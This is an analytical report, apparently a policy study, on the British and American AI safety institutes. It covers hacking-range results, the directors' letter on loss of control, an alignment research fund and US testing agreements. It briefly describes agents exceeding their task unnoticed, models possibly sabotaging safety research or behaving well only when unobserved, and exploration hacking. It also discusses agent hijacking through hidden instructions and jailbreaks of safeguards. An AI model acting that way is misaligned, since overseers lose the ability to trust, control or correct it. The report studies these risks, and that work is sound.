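AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, it has automated protection on its machines and no planted route to the goal, so the model has to find its own. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

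On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so.

| Model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That was the best of twelve attempts. A typical one took about three times as long and cost $168, but the difference hardly matters to an attacker because a human expert would charge far more for the same work. The model's consistency is more striking than its record time. It succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this range is probably above 78%, though it could still fail occasionally.

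The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Engadget quotes AISI's view that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had reported.

Several features of the test made it easier than an attack on a well-run company. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that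 the released model had stricter protections.

Another set-up error, a mistake in the network, gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models had in effect started "from a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore supports the claim that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but gives much less support to the claim that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version. It had learned one lesson from July and ran every attempt with the internet off, but it still got an important setting wrong four months after promising extra checks on its tests.

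Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Both statements seem fair, because the test network lacked human defenders but may still have been more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* pointed out.

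Safeguards on the released model give only temporary protection. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker can't enforce limits on how people use it. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Attackers will therefore be able to use similar models without safeguards within about a year, which is a good reason to test models with their safeguards off.

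Haigh advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix known weaknesses within hours and keep tested backups. He said none of this advice was new. In April, ministers had already written to business leaders that AI was becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). AISI added a reason to hurry and to throw out risk assessments from 2025 or earlier. That helps only if organisations act on it, and they would still have to pay for any new systems.

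### The letter to the prime minister

TRT Haber reported that AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with Burnham before publishing them. On 29 November, AISI's directors also wrote to warn him of a much larger danger. AISI published the message the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

AI companies now use their existing models to help build the next ones, and the directors thought this had brought recursive self-improvement "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. Clear signs of it might appear only after it had begun, the directors added, as UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* relayed from Politico. They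 wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain".

The cyber tests support only part of this. They show that the best models of late 2026 can carry out long attacks on simulated networks, and that models from earlier in the year could not complete the hardest ones. They do not measure how much AI research a model can do unaided. The July accident is more relevant to control, since agents went beyond their task and nobody noticed for days. But it consisted of a few connected events under unusual conditions.

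To conclude that capabilities could outrun control, the directors also needed to judge how fast oversight is improving. AISI has no doubling time for oversight, and its evidence is mixed. In December 2025 DSIT announced that AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a general way round them had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Those safeguards are meant to prevent human misuse, however, and may do little to restrain a system that is improving itself. The directors' conclusion is best understood as an expert forecast informed by, but not derived from, the tests.

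Nobody yet has reliable evidence that today's methods will work on much more capable systems. This would be true whether alignment were easy or very hard, so the missing evidence is a reason for caution but should not make anyone more confident that alignment is very hard.

The fact that nobody has seen self-improvement without human involvement isn't much comfort, because if the signs appear only after it begins, a government that waits for them will be late. The weakness of this argument is that it would justify alarm at almost any time, so much depends on the directors' view that the prospect has come closer recently. They see unreleased models and talk to several competing companies, so they can judge this better than most people. But outsiders can't check that judgement as they can check a score on a cyber range.

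Burnham repeated the directors' uncertainty when he quoted them to MPs, but he sounded more confident than they did when he said in his own words that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

### How much did the letter change?

Burnham announced his response on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. As set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, countries would commit to four aims:

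- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with the institute.

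The letter probably did not prompt all this, although Burnham quoted it and asked AISI to publish it. It was one day old when he announced the committee, and officials had probably been planning for longer. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter.

The G20 plan was older still. By late September Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency and to seek one set of global principles and standards, according to *Andy Burnhamas* on the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt. AISI had also already contributed to the work on standards by publishing its view of the best technical practice for AI developers on 12 October.

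Burnham had changed his mind before then. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. AISI's accident became public within weeks of his arrival, but it was one of many pressures. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the race to superintelligence, and Burnham acknowledged the risks soon afterwards. The heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had also written to him, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the UK Parliament published a committee's questions to the government about whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough.

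Then, in the week before the hearing, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. An attack that stops people getting their benefits would draw a prime minister's attention even without a letter.

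The letter probably had a narrower effect. It gave Burnham an official technical judgement that he could quote in public, from people who don't sell AI models, and it moved the argument from hacking to loss of control. Without AISI, he would have had to rely on the companies or on researchers outside government for that judgement. AISI's influence also went beyond the letter, since 10 Downing Street described conversations with the institute over the preceding days.

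This is much better than the failure Whittlestone and Clark feared. But the announcements of 30 November did not oblige any company to do anything. Other governments still had to agree to the compact, and the standards were to be proposals for discussion. Burnham said that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time held until then, the best models would be able to complete hacking tasks almost six times as long.

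## Public money for alignment research: the Alignment Project

AISI's directors told Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. In July 2025 AISI had launched a fund, the Alignment Project, to pay outside researchers to look for better techniques, and it awarded the first grants in February 2026. AISI's hacking tests would be useful even if alignment were easy, but the fund makes sense mainly if alignment is hard. The fund therefore matters a good deal to the claim that AISI is worth investing in however hard alignment turns out to be.

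### Who pays, and for what

The fund opened with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the government's argument that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million per project and a share of £5 million in Amazon Web Services computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Private investors also offered to back start-ups.

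The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). AISI shortlisted 101 of them. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its plan with a "research sponsor", as AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* had set out. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short.

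New backers filled most of that gap. In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and named 60 projects that would share £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each if all the money goes on grants. The total combines money from governments, companies and charities. Canada's safety institute programme, for example, is paying for two projects at the Canadian research institute Amii (2026). AISI did not say in its announcement how much of the total came from British taxpayers.

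Some of the winners made their names outside AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI should have explained in its announcement how it handled that conflict of interest, but it did not.

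### Safety cases with parts missing

AISI organises its own alignment research around safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. A safety case starts from a main claim, for example that a model will not sabotage the research it helps with, and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on something people can check.

Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for the alignment of a very capable system, so AISI's alignment team (2025) writes sketches that show where the argument still lacks support. The team turns these gaps into problems in established fields, such as theoretical computer science, and looks for experts in those fields who don't yet work on alignment. It thought that researchers had already identified enough problems to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. This is the main reason for having a fund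 as well as an in-house team.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a system after they have built it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This would be a serious fault if a company relied on such an argument to release a model, but it matters less when AISI uses a safety case sketch to decide what research to pay for.

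The team began with honesty because a deceptive system can hide its other flaws, while people could ask an honest one whether a plan might cause harm. It hopes to prove "asymptotic guarantees", meaning proofs that a training method will produce an honest system if it has enough data, computing power and time. Even a successful proof would usually allow a small error rate. If that rate is 0.1%, the system will get about 1,000 of every million answers wrong. That may be tolerable if the errors are random, but a misaligned system could concentrate its errors on the few answers that matter most.

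### How debate is supposed to work

Debate is one way to train for honesty. Two models argue about a question in front of a less knowledgeable judge, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that honesty wins because a false argument must contain an error somewhere, which the opponent can point out.

Suppose a model claims that a new drug is safe, and its argument depends on 100 statements about chemistry all being true. The judge has time to check only one. If a second model identifies statement 63 as false, the judge can confirm the error and rule against the first model without checking the other 99 statements.

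Now suppose one statement is false but neither model can find it. The second model can only say there is probably a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a statement at random, it has a 99% chance of being true, so the false argument will probably win. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Irving told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that Beth Barnes discovered the problem at OpenAI, in experiments where people debated physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers.

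*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules, which AISI's team has adopted for its safety case sketch. The second model no longer has to find the flaw. It gives a probability for each statement, and the first model must say which probability is wrong and in which direction. In the drug example, the second model could give every statement 99%. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 statements are true is then

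$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the argument probably fails. To rescue it, the first model has to show that one of the estimates is too low. If it picks a statement at random and bets that it is true, it will be right 99 times in 100. The second model predicted exactly that, so the first gains nothing on average.

Raising every estimate from 99% to 100% moves the conclusion from 37% to certainty, so tiny errors decide the outcome. Under these rules, an honest model may be unable to win with such an unstable argument even if the drug is safe, but an honest second model can still defeat a false argument. Rejecting some good answers is much safer than accepting bad ones, but a company in a hurry may not want a method that rejects good answers.

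A developer that trained a model this way would still have to defend four claims, according to AISI's team:

- The model has learned to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
- The model behaves similarly after release.
- Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

The new rules mainly help with the second claim. The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategies during training so that training never rewards them. A judge with predictable blind spots could undermine the second claim, however good the rules are.

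Irving said in the same interview that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. He added that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of rounds of debate. Researchers can therefore learn little from experiments on them about debates between systems that could argue competently for hours, which is why he thinks the mathematics is worth doing now.

### What the researchers have published

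AISI's researchers have published more than the grant winners so far because they started earlier. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) acknowledges that its argument is "not strong with current techniques".

The experimental work is further along. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also asked the models to distinguish AISI's tests from records of real use, and the models did little better than chance. This makes it less likely that the models behave well in the tests only because they recognise them. But Souly and colleagues warn that the tests could miss a model that might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. More realistic tests therefore reduce the problem that begins above level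 3 on Martin's scale, but do not remove it.

Irving also described work at AISI by David Africa, who found that training a model to be consistent can make its written reasoning harder to understand. A later experiment with lighter training avoided this problem. The result is modest but useful for developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

Among the outside projects, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) lists the Alignment Project as a funder. It examines a method in which developers, before final tuning, train a model on text about how an AI should behave. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving also paid for the work, so the Project deserves only part of the credit.

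Theorists have also kept working on oversight, with two papers from October 2026, though it is unclear whether the Project funded either. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives an impossibility result for debates in which a model tries to prove a claim without revealing the secret information behind it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* describes a more efficient way for a weak checker to supervise a strong model by returning the model to earlier states. Its experiments use simple calculations on 50 selected images, and the strong model does about 60 times as much work as direct calculation would take. The paper presents the method as a proof of concept, and it is still far from supervising a real AI company's model.

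AISI's announcement describes the economics, the training method and LawZero's system only as plans. At the end of November 2026, less than ten months had passed since AISI named the winners, so a short list of papers is not yet evidence that the fund has failed. But it does mean that nobody can credit the fund with making a frontier model safer.

### Would someone else have paid?

AI companies have left room for this kind of research. Irving said that the companies do hardly any theory because decades of success have taught them to trust experiments. OpenAI partly agrees, and said that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

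The government's fund compares less favourably with charities. In June 2026 Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team founded Resolution, a non-profit, to work on alignment theory and experiments. They included Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led the fund's strategy and operations. Within weeks Coefficient Giving had promised Resolution $160 million, over four times the Alignment Project's total, though $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. If a government only wants to get more money to established alignment researchers, it is now competing with donors who have more to give them.

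The better case for a public fund is that it brings in new people. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers already makes it hard to spend the available money, and it doesn't currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring. It is also putting more effort into automating research than AISI's team did. Someone still has to persuade a good economist or complexity theorist to try alignment research, and help them choose a problem. AISI's sponsors did this for 101 shortlisted teams.

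AISI's in-house research also gives ministers something a university grant does not. Irving found that other governments listened more readily when AISI presented outside evidence alongside its own. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he had been wrong to think most useful safety research had to happen inside AI companies.

### Money from the companies

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support the fund. AISI tests models from some of the same companies, so the arrangement deserves suspicion. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were selected. This is easy to believe for the first round, because OpenAI joined after AISI had drawn up its shortlist.

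Later rounds would be a better test, because a fund that hoped for more company money might hesitate to pay for research showing that the companies' methods cannot work, even if no company asked it to hold back. Resolution gave a similar reason for staying outside the AI companies, saying it would be easier to "be loud from the outside" if it found only obstacles. AISI could reduce the risk by publishing each funder's share and letting people with no ties to the companies choose the projects.

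### A fund in a hurry

There may not be a second round. In February 2026 the government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that one was due to open that summer. By August AISI had said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there, so the departure of the people who ran the first round may or may not be the cause. AISI had announced no new round by mid-November.

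A research fund needs people who know which problems are worth solving, and several of them left AISI at once. Alignment work there continued, and AISI's researchers followed their October analysis of the summer's accident with a full paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

Speed is the other difficulty. AISI took almost seven months from launching the fund to announcing its awards, while Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirming the grant. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Coefficient Giving was judging a single organisation led by a famous researcher and AISI was judging 800 proposals in an open competition. But Irving thinks the most likely timing for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is within two or three years. If he is right, a grant winner might have time for only one or two rounds of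 results before developers needed them. He accepts it could take ten years, which would suit academic research much better. His new organisation benefits from a sense of urgency, but he was worried about the pace of safety research before he founded it.

### When the research is worth the money

This research matters most if alignment is moderately hard, because more work then makes it more likely that someone finds a solution in time. Debate is an example of the AI-assisted oversight that Martin places in this range. At level 8, where developers would need theory in advance, a breakthrough could be even more valuable, but £27 million is much less likely to produce one. If no method can work, the main benefit would come from showing this convincingly, which might persuade governments to stop companies from building such systems.

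If alignment is easy, the same research is close to worthless, because existing methods would already be enough and developers wouldn't need a proof about debate. The money might still make oversight cheaper or train some useful experts, but a government could get those benefits more directly.

Some of the research could also do harm. Silverstein and Ganguli's project will test whether a change to a model's design makes training faster, improves performance, and makes the results easier to steer. If the change speeds up training but doesn't make the results easier to steer, the fund will have helped companies build more capable systems without making them easier to align.

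## The American institute from 2023 to spring 2026: founding, renaming and new tasks

Britain's institute has kept most of its work through two changes of prime minister. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) faced a more difficult change of government in 2025, when Donald Trump, who rejected Joe Biden's AI policy, took office and revoked the executive order behind it.

### An institute inside a standards agency

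Vice President Kamala Harris announced US AISI in a speech in Britain during the week of the Bletchley Park summit, MeriTalk reported. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order gave the Commerce Department new duties, and the department put the institute inside NIST, its standards agency. Congress had not passed a law creating the institute, so a later president could change its work without asking Congress.

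The institute's founding tasks were broad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. Akin Gump's list also included reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy. By May 2024 the institute had a strategy covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

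The institute needed access to frontier models to test them. On 29 August 2024, under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also work with them on ways to reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding, so either company could withdraw.

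Biden gave the institute a bigger security role in October 2024. His memorandum on AI and national security made the Commerce Department the government's main contact for developers who volunteered for unclassified testing before release, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024).

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released 22 October) and OpenAI's o1 (5 December). Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new models with similar ones already available. Both models are now long out of date, so the methods matter more than the scores.

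| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. On the hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. The o1 result is more informative because the model solved all 15 challenges that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

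For o1, the hacking score counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting credit is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{10},$$

so a model that succeeds one time in ten gets credit about 65% of the time. This is a sensible way to measure danger, since an attacker can often keep trying and see at once whether an attack has worked. It does make the model look more reliable than it is. On a typical single attempt, o1 solved 35% of the challenges, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

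The biology tests showed how much a result can depend on the set-up. US AISI asked Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and the model did much worse than human experts on most kinds of question. It beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when testers gave it bioinformatics software.

Publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked against Sonnet in most of US AISI's attempts. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought the safeguard and biology results raised "alarming questions". The institutes were calmer, noting that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

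For the o1 test, US AISI also borrowed experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and two other parts of government, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. A government tester has a practical advantage here, because a company would find it much harder to get an intelligence agency's hackers to review its results.

The institutes had only a "limited period" of access to each model and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, which the testers could only partly work around. The scores therefore probably understate what the models could do. There was also at least one clerical error. NIST's web summary lists o1's score on the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks as 36%, while the technical report lists it as 46%. Sonnet had scored 36% on the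 same tasks a month earlier, so somebody may have copied the old figure.

None of the tests measured whether either model pursued its developers' aims. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against taking the Sonnet results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release, and repeated the warning for o1. This is a good precaution against false reassurance, but it only works if people read the report. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's, though both companies had seen them beforehand. In its own safety report on o1, OpenAI said that the two governments had tested the model but left out the results.

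NIST's summaries mention no change that either company made because of the tests. They are therefore better evidence that a government could get access and learn something than that its testing made a model safer.

### A new president and a new name

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Kelly left the following month, and planned job cuts at NIST threatened the institute's staff. The institute survived, and on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST.

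The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* argued that earlier policy had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. It promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Lutnick wanted CAISI to help American AI companies grow while keeping their systems secure, and to look for threats in foreign systems.

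Lutnick's complaint doesn't fit the institute very well, because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. A better argument for narrowing its work is that a technical body may find it easier to keep its funding when power changes hands if it stays out of disputes over discrimination. Democrats and Republicans both worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and experts can test whether a model helps with them, but the two parties are much less likely to agree on what counts as discrimination.

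Critics thought the government was giving up more than this. Paulo Carvao, in a piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because CAISI was supposed to uphold national security standards without using them to limit innovators. A month later, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the core mission was continuing under a new name, and that this reflected support from both parties.

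The two lists of tasks give some support to both views.

| Subject | Before 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of AI models | Security of AI systems, with voluntary industry standards |
| Model testing | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons |
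| Discrimination and privacy | Reduce discrimination and protect privacy | Not listed |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| AI developers | Government's main contact, from October 2024 | Government's main contact |
| Foreign AI | Not among the founding tasks | Compare it with American AI, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries | Coordinate with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of standards |

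The institute continued to test frontier models for security risks and remained the main contact for developers. Lutnick described the latter role in his statement without mentioning that Biden had created it. The clearest losses were the institute's work on discrimination, privacy and the authentication of AI-generated content. As in Britain, these losses matter most if alignment is easy.

The word "demonstrable" matters more if alignment is hard. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with hacking, but they may not be able to demonstrate that a model would escape human control until it is capable of doing so. Neither the founding announcement nor Lutnick's examples named loss of control. His examples don't exclude it, but an official who wanted to avoid the subject could easily cite the new wording. Britain's institute, by contrast, kept alignment and control on its published research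 agenda after its own renaming.

One of CAISI's new tasks could be more useful for alignment than it looks. CAISI has to search foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and for "other covert, malicious behavior". A misaligned model that behaves well only when it expects to be tested would pose a similar technical problem. Some methods for finding planted backdoors in Chinese models might therefore also help to find concealed aims in American ones, though nobody would have planted those aims and they could be much harder to recognise.

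After the institute was renamed again in autumn 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out almost the same tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The DeepSeek evaluation

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study frontier models from China. On 30 September CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

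The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI also found that an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini. The technology site iHLS reported that CAISI matched the models by performance rather than size. That seems a fair comparison for a customer who only cares about the result, but one well-priced American model can't establish that American models are generally cheaper. DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, so a company that runs them on its own computers may face different costs.

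The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it abandon the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The size of the danger is hard to judge because NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, which would be the same if the rates were 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%.

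NIST did give the underlying rates for jailbreaks. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Small differences in the set-up are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the finding was a useful warning to anyone building a product on DeepSeek's models.

The political test is easier to criticise. According to iHLS, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. A test built around one government's narratives can't show whether American models favour their own government's. The results can also depend heavily on the language of the questions. NIST reported that in a later CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of the party's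 talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

NIST added that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost 11 times their level then. That level was probably low, because R1 had only just come out.

Lutnick claimed more than the measurements could support. He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Less than a year earlier, the same institute had warned that its comparisons of Sonnet with other models were not reliable rankings or endorsements. The DeepSeek study was larger, and CAISI designed it to compare models, so it could support firmer conclusions. But Lutnick, who presented them, was also responsible for promoting American industry, which is a good reason for someone outside the government to repeat the tests.

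The evaluation used skills that the institute could apply to other work. NIST describes its work on agent hijacking as part of a wider effort to secure AI agents, whoever makes them. For a later study of DeepSeek V4, CAISI used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. NIST put the American lead over China at roughly eight months.

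An estimate like this is useful however hard alignment is, because a government can use it to judge roughly how long it has before a dangerous ability appears in models it can't control. The estimate could also do harm if alignment is very hard. Ministers who learn that a rival is eight months behind may decide that slowing down is too risky, even if their own experts recommend it. The same number could also support an agreement with China, since two countries at a similar level have more reason to bargain. CAISI's instructions to assess "adversary" systems and protect American dominance make the competitive use more likely.

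### Five companies instead of two

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The administration had dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name, but it had also extended the institute's access from two leading developers to five.

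By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

In its announcement, NIST did not name the models CAISI had evaluated or give the results. It said the agreements supported "voluntary product improvements", but gave no examples, so outsiders could not tell whether the extra access had made any model safer. CAISI still had no power to delay a release if it found something dangerous.

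## The American centre since April 2026: lost directors, halted reports and White House control

In May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five leading AI companies, its best access up to then. Over the same few months it lost two directors, the White House restricted its public reports, and senior officials apparently made little use of its tests in a major decision about two Anthropic models.

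### Two directors lost

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026. Four days later the White House had him removed, Transformer reported. Some officials thought the reason was the Trump administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in the Hindustan Times.

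Burns had the same conflict of interest as the people AISI recruits from the companies it tests, but the White House could have raised this before he started. Paul Christiano, who leads CAISI's work on AI safety, was already a similar case because he used to work at OpenAI. If a job at CAISI depends on how well the president gets on with an applicant's last employer, fewer good people will give up a company salary to apply.

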